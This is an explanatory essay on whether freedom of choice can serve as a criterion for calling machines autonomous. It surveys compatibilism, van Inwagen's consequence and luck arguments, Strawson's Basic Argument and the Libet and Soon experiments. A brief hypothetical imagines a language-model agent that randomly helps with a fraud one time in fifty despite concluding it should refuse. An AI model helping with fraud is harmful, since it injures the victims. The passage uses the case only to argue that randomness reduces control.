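# Freedom of choice as a criterion for artificial agents

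## What autonomy and freedom of choice mean for people and machines

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers generally call an agent autonomous when it carries out its task without a person controlling it. Some philosophers and official bodies apply a stricter criterion, freedom of choice, and call a machine autonomous only if it chooses what it does in something like the way a person chooses. This criterion is hard to apply, mostly because "autonomy" and "free choice" each refer to several different properties, and a machine can easily have one without the others.

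"Autonomy" began as a political word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks used it for city-states that governed themselves and hardly ever for a single person. Philosophers later extended it to people who govern themselves, and engineers now also apply it to machines such as robotic lawnmowers.

### Three things called autonomy

Operational autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention while it runs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten definitions of a software agent then in use and proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because it runs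 once and stops, and its output normally doesn't affect its later input. A thermostat does, because it switches the heating in response to the temperature, which changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser anticipated that the definition would include thermostats and accepted this as a consequence of keeping it broad.

Franklin and Graesser's definition does not involve choice. Even "its own agenda" is a weak requirement, because they count goals that somebody else designed into the system. They explain "autonomous" as exercising control over one's own actions, but they think every agent under their definition has that property, including a thermostat, so the control required must be minimal.

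Personal autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers largely agree on what destroys it, such as brainwashing and addiction, but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts their answers into four overlapping families. Coherentists hold that a person governs herself when the motive she acts on fits her own point of view, for instance her judgement about what is worth doing. On this view, an addict who doesn't object to his addiction can be autonomous, which many people find hard to accept. A second family of accounts requires that a person's motives respond to the reasons there really are, and a third requires that she can reason about her motives and revise them. According to the fourth, nobody governs herself if events beyond her control causally determine her motives.

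Free will is the capacity to choose among courses of action and to control which one is taken. It overlaps with personal autonomy but is not the same thing. A smoker who lights another cigarette against her better judgement may act freely, since she could have refused, yet fail to govern herself by her values. A person who governs herself well but cannot tell right from wrong might do something terrible without being to blame for it. Free will is much more closely connected to blame than autonomy is. Some philosophers define it as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, leaving open what that control is.

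Operational autonomy implies nothing about either of the others. A man who needs a carer's help with every meal has very little operational autonomy but may have as much free will as anyone. A robot vacuum cleaner can work alone for an hour, but few people would say it deliberates about which room to clean.

### Doing what you want and choosing what you want

Freedom of action means nothing stops you from doing what you want. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this was the only kind of freedom, and described a free person as one who finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. Freedom of the will also requires that what you want, or at least what you choose, is up to you.

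The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives an example of someone who has freedom of action but could not have chosen otherwise. Danielle's father offers her two puppies, one blond and one black, and tells her to keep whichever she likes. He does not know that she has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She picks up the black one. She had freedom of action, because nobody stopped her from doing what she wanted, but she could not have chosen the blond puppy.

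The original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives a sensible reason for the distinction. Whether people succeed in what they set out to do depends partly on things wholly outside their control, such as a locked door or a broken leg. It seems odd to hold people responsible for such things, so they must be responsible mainly for their choices.

Danielle's case also makes it hard to interpret the phrase "could have done otherwise", which appears in nearly every discussion of the subject. For a long time many philosophers read it as a conditional, meaning that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. This is true of Danielle, because if she had wanted the blond puppy, she would not have had the condition and would have picked it up. The conditional reading therefore implies that she could have done something she plainly could not do. On the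 rival, categorical reading, she could have done otherwise only if she could still have chosen differently with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including her condition. This reading gives the right answer about Danielle, but it sets a very demanding standard.

The difference between these readings matters a great deal for machines. A chess program that has just moved its bishop would have moved a knight if its calculations had favoured the knight, so something close to the conditional reading is true of it. But if the program is deterministic, it will move the bishop every time it is restarted from exactly the same state.

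### Alternative possibilities and sourcehood

Most theories of free will start from one of two conditions, alternative possibilities or sourcehood, and many include both. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, illustrates them with his drive to work. If free will requires alternative possibilities, he drives freely only if he could also have chosen to cycle or to skip work. If it requires sourcehood, he drives freely only if he is the source of the choice and it does not ultimately derive from anything outside him. The usual picture of alternative possibilities is a forking path. Sourcehood distinguishes things you do, such as picking up a cup of coffee, from things that merely happen in you, such as the beating of your heart.

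Something can have alternatives without being the source of what it does in any interesting sense. A die, for example, can land on any of six faces but has no control over which. Philosophers disagree more about whether a person can be the source of an action without having an alternative to it. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a thought experiment to show that a person can. In a later version, a neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Bush, the device will make him vote for Clinton instead. Jones decides on Clinton by himself, so the device does nothing. He could not have decided otherwise, yet the decision seems to be his and he seems responsible for it. Critics reply with a dilemma. If Jones's earlier inclinations fix his decision, then anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility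 will deny that he is responsible. If they don't fix it, he could still have decided on Bush at the last moment, so he had an alternative.

Sourcehood also comes in different strengths. On a modest version, an agent is the source of an action when it comes from her own deliberation and that deliberation is reasons-responsive, meaning that she can recognise reasons and would act differently if they were different. A stronger version requires her to be the *ultimate* source, so that something necessary for the action begins with her and no earlier state of the world was enough to produce it. The most extreme version is complete freedom of choice, limited neither by prior causes nor by a character that the agent did not choose. The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre came close to claiming this for everyone, holding that nothing limits human freedom except freedom itself. It is very doubtful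 whether even human beings could have complete freedom.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens next, appears to threaten both conditions. If only one future is possible, an agent never has more than one path open to her. And if the causes of her action were in place before she was born, it is hard to see how she could be its ultimate source.

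Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe in determinism, and David Lewis, one of the best-known compatibilists of the last century, thought it was false. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name, is the view that people have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve praise or blame. In *Free will*, Strawson (2011) finds the argument for that conclusion very strong, but thinks the experience of choosing leaves many people convinced that they are absolutely responsible, whatever the arguments.

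In autumn 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 professional philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view.) Opinion seems fairly stable. In departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% and libertarianism fell from 13.8% to 12.8% (PhilPapers, *Free will*).

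There are good reasons not to make too much of these numbers. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, most of the questions came from English-language traditions, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that a majority among philosophers is a guide to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* also warns that many authors now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility rather than free will, so two respondents who chose the same answer may have agreed on little.

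Still, the split bears fairly directly on machines. If libertarianism is right, a computer that runs deterministically cannot have free will, however clever it is. If the sceptics are right, no machine has the kind of free will that makes blame deserved, and no person does either. Only compatibilists, who are the majority in the survey, have to look at what a machine can do before deciding whether it has free will.

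### Four systems to compare

The simplest case to consider is a thermostat, which senses only temperature and operates a single switch.

A chess program, unlike a thermostat, compares options before acting. At each turn it lists the legal moves, looks ahead at the replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. However, its programmers decided in advance what counts as a good position.

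A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next) joined to memory, planning and tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. If someone asks it to fix a bug in a program, it will read files, try a change, run the tests and try again if they fail. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the surrounding software often draws one at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Unlike the chess program, the agent can also describe its options in ordinary language and give reasons for picking one, though those reasons may not be what produced the action.

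The remaining case is a competent adult, such as someone signing a contract in normal circumstances. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) contrasts such a person with one who is sleepwalking, drunk or acting under a compulsion. The competent adult serves as a control, because a standard that both she and the thermostat fail may be good metaphysics but can't distinguish people from machines.

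All four count as autonomous agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition, though only the adult can go to prison. The chess program counts only if it plays whole games and doesn't just analyse one position and stop.

### What the criterion is for

The most obvious reason to want a criterion of choice is to assign blame. When a machine injures somebody, people want to know who is responsible, and responsibility is widely thought to require free will. List points out that judges already draw this kind of distinction when they treat a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker.

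How much freedom blame requires depends largely on what blame is for, however. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) concentrates on blame that people deserve simply because they did wrong, whether or not any good comes of it. This kind of blame seems to require free will, because it would be unfair to blame people in this way for something that was not up to them. Hobbes instead justified blame and punishment because they deter and reform people. On his view, the threshold for a machine could be quite low, because there is some point in correcting a machine if that changes its future behavior, whether or not it deserves correction.

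Defining autonomy also matters for regulation, because a law or military directive that restricts "autonomous" systems has to specify which systems it covers. The restriction may cover a great many ordinary devices if the word refers only to operational autonomy, and perhaps none if it refers to free will.

Another question is whether a machine's choices are its own. If a language-model agent refuses to help with a fraud, one could credit the agent or the company that trained it to refuse. This is a question about sourcehood and personal autonomy, and it can arise even when no one has done anything wrong. People also ask it about each other, such as when a child of strict parents grows up to share all their opinions.

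## Why complete freedom of choice is disputed even for humans

Three well-known arguments, none of which relies on brain experiments, suggest that nobody has complete freedom of choice. The consequence argument is that if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise. The luck argument is that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance. Anyone who accepts both has to give up on free will, whatever physicists discover about determinism. The Basic Argument applies whether or not determinism is true, because it concerns where a person's character comes from.

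### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, gave this argument its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. Nobody has any say over the laws of nature or over what happened before they were born. So nobody has any say over what follows from these, including their own acts.

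In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) counts a person as having free will if she is at least sometimes able to do more than one thing when she decides. The argument therefore concerns alternative possibilities and does not address sourcehood. Anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's example of Jones and the neurosurgeon can accept the argument and still hold people responsible.

The book contains three formal versions of the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the third in detail. Suppose Tim has a third martini at a party, and call this fact P. Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature together. "N P" means that P is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. The argument uses two rules. Under Rule Alpha, if something is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about it. Under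 Rule Beta, N q follows from N p and N (if p then q).

1. If determinism is true, then it is necessary that if H and L are both true, P is true.
2. So it is necessary that if H is true, then if L is true, P is true.
3. So N (if H, then if L then P). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. N H, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. So N (if L then P). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
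6. N L, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So N P. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

Tim never had any choice about the third martini. Since P could be any truth at all, nobody ever has a choice about anything.

The operator N is there to avoid the old mistake of concluding that P is necessary because it follows necessarily from H and L, and H and L are true. "It will rain tomorrow" follows necessarily from itself, but rain tomorrow is not necessary, even if it is going to happen. Van Inwagen claims only that nobody can do anything about the past and the laws, not that they are logically necessary.

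Step 1 states what determinism means, and nobody seriously disputes Alpha. Steps 4 and 6 also seem sound, so most of the early criticism concerned Beta. Beta seems to hold in ordinary cases. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth ends. But in 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to a principle that Beta implies. Their example is a fair coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. But somebody did have a choice about its landing neither, because she could have tossed it.

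Van Inwagen conceded that Beta is invalid and redefined N. In the new version, N P means that P is true and nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, P *might* be false. This deals with the coin case, because if somebody had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that replacing "would" with "might" makes the premises stronger and so easier to deny, and offers versions in which only one premise has to change. The technical problem therefore looks fixable, and the serious disagreement is about what it means to say that Tim could have stopped at two.

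### Could Tim have stopped at two?

Many compatibilists used to reply with the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise". On this reading, "Tim could have stopped at two" means that he would have stopped at two if he had chosen to. The premises of the consequence argument are then true, because nobody would succeed in changing the past or the laws even if they chose to. But the conclusion is false, since Tim would have stopped if he had chosen to. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so Beta must be invalid.

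But the conditional reading gives the wrong answer about Danielle and the blond puppy, and compatibilists have mostly abandoned the simple version for this reason. Incompatibilists add that Beta, suitably repaired, is more plausible than any of the replacement accounts of "can" that compatibilists have offered, especially as compatibilists don't agree on one.

David Lewis made a subtler reply in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and he has just put his hand down on his desk. He claims that he was able to raise it instead. If he had raised it, then either the remote past or the laws would have been different, and Lewis says it would have been the laws. This sounds as though he claims the power to break laws of nature, but he distinguishes two abilities:

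- the ability to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken;
- the ability to do something that would itself break a law, or cause a law-breaking event.

Lewis claims only the first ability. He agrees that nobody has the second, which a person would need to throw a stone faster than light. If he had raised his hand, a small event that broke a law of nature would already have happened shortly before, perhaps in his brain, and raising his hand would not have caused it. Philosophers call this event a local miracle.

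The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis escapes the charge of absurdity, but that his opponents have a point, because it is difficult to believe that anyone has even the weaker ability. It is natural to think that people can do only what they can do *given* the past and the laws. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends the part about the past, which he takes from the philosopher Carl Ginet: "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." He then argues that anyone who believes in both determinism and free will has to accept a very odd ability.

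Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws of nature already guarantee that Tim will have his third martini at 7:07. Then he will refrain only if something causally impossible happens in the meantime. If he is able to refrain, he is able to do something that he will do only if something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen also imagines a believer in determinism and free will who somehow knows that she will answer "yes" to an important question next week. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs her to promise to say "no", and she replies that she couldn't keep the promise. But according to her own philosophy she may well be able to say "no", and van Inwagen isn't sure what her best excuse would be.

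He does not think this refutes compatibilism. He advises compatibilists to admit the consequence and say "So sue me". They can point out that the miracles would be tiny and will never happen, because determinism guarantees that Tim won't use his ability to stop at two. In their support, he notes that a window pane may be causally determined never to break, yet it would still break if somebody threw a brick at it.

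The pane is a pretty good analogy, since abilities don't generally vanish because nobody uses them. But it also takes the compatibilist back to the original difficulty. What is true of the pane is a conditional, and a conditional was true of Danielle as well. To explain why Tim could have stopped and Danielle couldn't have picked up the blond puppy, a compatibilist has to say something about their capacities, for instance that Tim can recognise a reason to stop drinking and act on it while Danielle's condition blocks any reason she might have. Such an account might work. (List defends alternatives in another way, by locating them at a higher level of description than physics.)

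If the consequence argument works, a competent adult in a deterministic world has no more alternatives than a chess program does, though she would differ from the program in many other ways.

### The luck argument

Free choice is disputed even if determinism is false. Whether quantum mechanics has already shown determinism to be false is controversial, but suppose it has, and that some human choices are undetermined. In *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen discussed an argument that this makes matters worse, because no one controls an act that happens by chance. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism (2012)* explains that he named it the *Mind* argument after the philosophical journal, which had often published such objections.

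In 2000 he gave the argument a new form, which *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism* (Babakhanian, 2024) quotes at length. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that this was a free act and that nothing determined it.
2. God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute before she spoke and lets it run forward again. He does this a thousand times.
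3. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. As the replays accumulate, the proportion settles near some figure. In van Inwagen's example she ends up telling the truth 493 times and lying 508 times.
4. Anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.
5. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too.
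6. If it was merely a matter of chance whether Alice lied or told the truth, it was not up to her. So it was not a free act after all.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results the observers might see: the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth could settle between zero and one, she could do the same thing every time, or the proportion could keep changing. Van Inwagen considers only the first. If Alice told the truth in all thousand replays, nobody would be tempted to attribute her choice to chance.

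However, the argument probably doesn't need the statistics, because one possible replay in which Alice lies is enough. Her memories, values and thoughts up to the moment of choice are exactly the same in that replay as in the original. So nothing about her explains why she lied in one and told the truth in the other, and she seems lucky to have been honest the first time.

Step 4 moves from "undetermined" to "a matter of chance", and a libertarian can object that these are different. A tossed coin has no reason to land heads, whereas Alice has reasons for whichever thing she does, such as respect for the truth or fear of the consequences. The two main libertarian replies are attempts to identify what else Alice has that the coin lacks.

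### Self-forming actions and agent causation

The American philosopher Robert Kane places indeterminism in the choices he thinks matter for freedom, those where people are torn, typically between duty and what they would rather do. Each side has some support in the person's character. Her effort to resolve the conflict is partly indeterministic, so its outcome is open. Whichever option she chooses, she chooses it for her own reasons, and the choice helps shape her character. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions, and he also uses them to explain how someone can be responsible for acts that were never in doubt. An honest cashier who would never consider stealing from the till deserves credit, on this view, because her earlier struggles helped make her honest.

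Kane's theory has the advantage of requiring nothing supernatural, only that some of the processes in a deliberating person are probabilistic. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, asks how this could help. If someone improves her character through efforts that are partly random and partly the product of the character she already had, she could still ask, "why am I not merely lucky?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further objection. Kane can say that a person's reasons caused her choice, though only with some probability, and this makes the choice look less like a random twitch. But those reasons also had causes, deterministic or probabilistic, which go back to events before she was born. So she is not the first cause of anything, although Kane wanted her to be.

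Agent causation is a bolder proposal. Normally one event causes another. Joe's choice causes him to throw a rock, and the throw causes a window to break. Defenders of agent causation say that no event causes the choice, not even Joe's thought that throwing the rock might be fun. In their view, Joe himself causes it, and since he is a person and not an event, he isn't the sort of thing that has a cause. He starts a new causal chain, much as theologians have said God does.

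Many philosophers find agent causation unintelligible. Joe existed both before and after he chose, so it is hard to see how Joe, rather than some change in him, could explain why the choice happened when it did. Van Inwagen has a different objection, which applies even if agent causation exists. In about half of the replays, Alice agent-causes whatever in her brain leads to telling the truth, and in the other half she agent-causes whatever leads to lying. The observers will still think that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance.

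Babakhanian applies this test to recent interpreters of Thomas Aquinas. Some locate free choice in the intellect, which can find several courses of action reasonable and none compulsory. Others locate it in the will, which settles the matter when reason can't. When critics ask why the agent chose one course rather than another, both groups eventually answer that she just did. This answer might be true, since explanations have to stop somewhere, but it would not reassure the observers.

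Van Inwagen himself believes that people have free will. He thinks the luck argument must contain a mistake, but he admits that he cannot find it and concludes that free will is a mystery. This position is of little use to someone who wants a criterion to apply to machines.

### Why randomness is not freedom

The replays can only be imagined in Alice's case, but engineers can do something very similar with a language-model agent. They can save its complete state, let it act, restore the state and let it act again. An ordinary random-number generator is a deterministic program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value. If the software uses one to pick each fragment of text, restoring the starting value should in principle produce the same action every time. If it gets its random numbers from an undetermined physical process, such as radioactive decay, the agent may act differently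 on the second run.

The agent with the radioactive source has alternatives in the categorical sense, which Tim lacks in a deterministic world. But hardly anyone would say that the engineers gave it free will by plugging in the source. If that were enough, a thermostat would also gain free will if it were made to check a Geiger counter before switching on the heating.

Randomness can reduce an agent's control. Suppose an agent correctly concludes that it should refuse to help with a fraud, but a random draw leads it to help one time in fifty. It is less responsive to reasons than a deterministic agent that always refuses. Random choice is sometimes useful, as in poker, where a predictable player loses money. Even then, a good player controls when and how often she randomises, but not how a particular draw turns out.

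Libertarians do not claim that just any randomness makes an action free, but they must explain why randomness in a brain is better than randomness in a machine. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that they cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as free. If he is right, a person whose neurons occasionally tip one way or the other by chance is no freer than the agent with the radioactive source. Kane could reply that a person *tries* to do the right thing and sometimes succeeds, whereas a decaying atom does not try to do anything. That is true, but then the trying distinguishes the person from the atom, and she could try just as hard in a deterministic world.

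### Strawson's Basic Argument

In 1924 the American lawyer Clarence Darrow defended Richard Loeb, a rich young man who had confessed to murder. "He did not make himself," Darrow told the court, "and yet he is to be compelled to pay." The weakness of this defence is that nobody made himself, so if Darrow was right, nobody is responsible for anything. The British philosopher Galen Strawson accepts that conclusion, at least for the strongest kind of responsibility.

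Strawson explains what he means by "true" responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. It is the kind that would make it intelligible for someone to deserve eternal torment or eternal bliss for what they did. One need not believe in hell to understand the idea, and Strawson thinks many atheists believe they have this kind of responsibility. Shortened slightly, his argument runs:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are, mentally speaking.
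2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But you can make such a choice only if you already have some principles of choice, such as values or preferences, to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, you must be truly responsible for those principles, so you must have chosen them as well. For that you needed earlier principles, and so on.
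6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people can change. Someone with a bad temper can take up meditation and become calmer. But whether she wants to become calmer, and whether she has the persistence to succeed, depends on what she was already like, which ultimately comes from heredity and early experience. Chance may have played a part too, but she wasn't responsible for that either.

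The third step is demanding but reasonable, given what Strawson means by true responsibility. If her character just happened to her, it is hard to see how she could deserve hell for it. The regress in steps 4 to 6 also looks sound. Choosing a value on no basis, if that is possible, would be like picking one at random.

The first step seems obvious, though some philosophers have tried to avoid it by separating the self from the character. In their view, Alice's character inclines her to lie, and Alice herself considers that inclination and decides whether to follow it. This fits how difficult choices feel. Strawson replies that her self must decide as it does either because of the way it is or partly by chance. If it decides because of the way it is, we can still ask whether she is responsible for the way it is, just as we can ask about her character.

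This leaves step 2, which some people accept while insisting that they did make themselves. Immanuel Kant held that man must have made himself good or evil by free choice, and John Patten, the British education minister when Strawson was writing, thought it "self-evident" that each individual chooses whether to be good or bad while growing up. Neither explains what the child would base that choice on. It is better to reject step 2.

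### Does Strawson set the bar too high?

Most compatibilists say that a person who did not choose the character she started with can still be responsible for what she does, because she thought about it, understood the reasons and wasn't acting under compulsion. Similarly, it would be odd to say that a cook isn't responsible for a dinner just because he didn't make the vegetables from nothing. Haas, in *Argument Against Free Will*, puts the point in terms of sourcehood: factors beyond our control may have made us what we are, but we can still be the source of what we do, because it is up to us whether we exercise control over our conduct.

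The American philosopher Daniel Dennett develops this kind of reply at book length in *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984). The abilities to foresee and avoid trouble, learn from mistakes, and reconsider one's aims are worth wanting, and all of them can exist in a deterministic world. Having created yourself out of nothing is not obviously worth wanting, because nobody would have been there to benefit from the choice, and there is little point in mourning the lack of something nobody could have.

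Strawson agrees that people can have the compatibilist sort of responsibility, but he objects that it isn't the sort they think they have. He imagines someone about to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note who finds a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear to her that what she does next is entirely up to her, and it will go on seeming so even if she believes in determinism and accepts the Basic Argument. He also says that the argument has convinced nearly all the students he has discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years.

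This is weak evidence about what people ordinarily believe, because students who have just heard a clever argument from their professor are not a very good sample. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, thinks that some commonsense ideas about responsibility support the requirement that people create themselves, and others contradict it. It seems unfair to blame a man for a nature he never chose. But people also blame a man for his cruelty without checking whether he chose to be cruel, and few would withdraw the blame on learning that he didn't. If common sense is divided like this, Strawson can't rely on it to establish step 2.

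Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, is also a sceptic about free will, though for a different reason from Strawson's, and he draws practical conclusions from his scepticism. He thinks agent causation would give people free will if it existed, but that it fits badly with modern physics. He would give up blame and punishment that rest on what people deserve. Society could still protect itself from dangerous offenders, much as it quarantines people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and it could still try to reform them. Much ordinary criticism would also survive, since telling someone that she has hurt you can change how she behaves. If the conviction of being free is as stubborn as Strawson thinks, it is uncertain whether people could live like this.

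The dispute between Dennett and Strawson is partly verbal, because both accept that nobody creates himself and that people can deliberate and respond to reasons. Their substantive disagreement is over whether anyone ever deserves to suffer for what he did. Dennett can justify punishing a murderer by the benefits of a system that holds competent people to account. It is much harder for compatibilists to show that the murderer deserves punishment regardless of any benefits, and on that point Strawson's argument is strong.

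### What this means for a criterion for machines

The common objection that a machine cannot really choose, because it only does what its programming and training lead it to do, is by itself step 2 of the Basic Argument applied to machines. It counts equally against the competent adult, who does what her genes and upbringing lead her to do, perhaps with some element of chance. Anyone who thinks the adult is nonetheless free must explain what else she has. One possible answer is that she understands what she is doing. Another is that no designer picked her values for a purpose, which raises a separate dispute about manipulation. Either answer may be good, but neither concerns complete freedom.

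A language-model agent with permission to retrain itself might in one respect come closer than people do to choosing its own character. It could examine its values, describe the values it would prefer and train a new version to match. No human can revise herself so thoroughly. But the agent would choose its new values using its old ones, which came from the company that first trained it, so the regress would apply to it just as it does to the woman who takes up meditation. Repeating the procedure would not bring the agent any closer to true responsibility in Strawson's sense.

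A regulator or court that required complete freedom before calling a machine autonomous would therefore reach the same answer for a thermostat, a language-model agent and an adult signing a contract. No manufacturer could meet the requirement. A deterministic machine fails it because prior causes determine what the machine does, and adding randomness makes the machine less predictable without giving it more control over the outcome.

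## Libet's experiment and what it shows about human choice

Nobody could pass a test of complete freedom, so it makes more sense to ask whether a machine chooses in the way people do. Answering that requires knowing something about how people choose. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Many people have taken it to show that free will is an illusion.

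### The task and the clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students, though they could use little of the data from one of them. Each student sat in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light circle a small screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had made one full turn, the student could flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment. In most sessions the experimenters asked the students to let the urge come by itself rather than plan when to move. Afterwards the student reported where the spot had been when he or she first became aware of wanting to move.

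Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. An electrode on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in the brain's electrical activity that begins before a voluntary movement. The shift is hard to see in the recording of a single movement, so Libet and colleagues averaged the recordings of 40 movements at a time. The table shows their average times, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

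| Event | Most series without planning | Series with some planning |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | 535 | 1,025 |
| Student first wants to move, by his or her own report | 192 | 233 |
| Muscle becomes active | 0 | 0 |

In the unplanned series, then, the potential began about a third of a second before the student reported any wish to move. (In five further series without planning, it began only about 270 milliseconds before the movement, which leaves a much smaller gap.)

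To check how precisely the students could read the fast clock, Libet and colleagues gave them weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they felt them. On average the students placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error moves the wish closer to the movement and so makes the gap slightly larger. When the students reported when they moved, they gave a time 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The reports are evidently not accurate to within a few hundredths of a second, but errors of that size would not close a gap of 350 milliseconds. A bigger problem is that experimenters know when a pulse occurred but cannot independently find out when an urge did.

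### What Libet concluded

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to initiate, or at least prepare, a spontaneous act before the person is aware of intending anything. *Volition and the Brain*, a later look back at the experiment, explains that causes must come before their effects, so an intention that appears after the brain activity cannot have started it.

Libet and colleagues did not conclude that people have no conscious control. The wish to move appeared 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, which they thought left time for a conscious "veto". Some students reported suppressing an urge and then waiting for another. Libet and colleagues also said that their evidence did not rule out that people consciously initiate an action when they deliberate beforehand.

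The veto is also open to question, because a decision to stop is itself something a brain does. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let people choose between pressing a key quickly when a cue appeared and holding back briefly. Brain activity from before the cue predicted which they would do. Earlier brain activity may not make either the urge to move or the veto unfree, but if it makes the urge unfree, it seems to make the veto unfree as well.

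It is also unclear which decision Libet timed. Before the spot started moving, the students had agreed to flex their wrists. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that they had therefore made a conscious decision to move, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment. A person who decides at breakfast to go for a run, and later finds herself getting up from her chair, is still in control of her life even if she can't say what made her get up at that moment.

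### Predicting left or right

A readiness potential might also show only that a person is getting ready to do something, without showing what. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people two buttons to choose from and examined brain activity from much longer before the choice than Libet had.

Soon and colleagues tested 36 people and picked 14 who pressed left and right about equally often without being told to. Each lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, participants pressed either button and then identified the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. On about nine trials in ten, they reported deciding within the last second before the press. The researchers dropped two participants because of how they had behaved in the scanner. For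 the other twelve, they trained a program to recognise which patterns of brain activity went with each button.

The program found information about the coming choice in a region at the very front of the brain seven seconds before participants reported making it. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind nerve cell activity, so the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds. An error in reading the letters could not explain a lead that long.

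However, the predictions were not very accurate. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55–60%, when guessing would give 50%. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached at most 57%. The low accuracy doesn't prove that the decision was still open, because a better instrument might predict it more accurately. But the results don't show that the brain had already decided either, since a slight early leaning towards one button would explain them just as well.

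Even the slight advantage over guessing may not come from the brain preparing a choice. People are bad at behaving randomly, and what they pressed last time affects what they press next. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, suggest that the program may have picked up this dependence. They were commenting on a later experiment, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, but they think the button experiments raise similar difficulties. Soon and colleagues had anticipated the objection and reported that their participants' sequences of left and right presses looked random.

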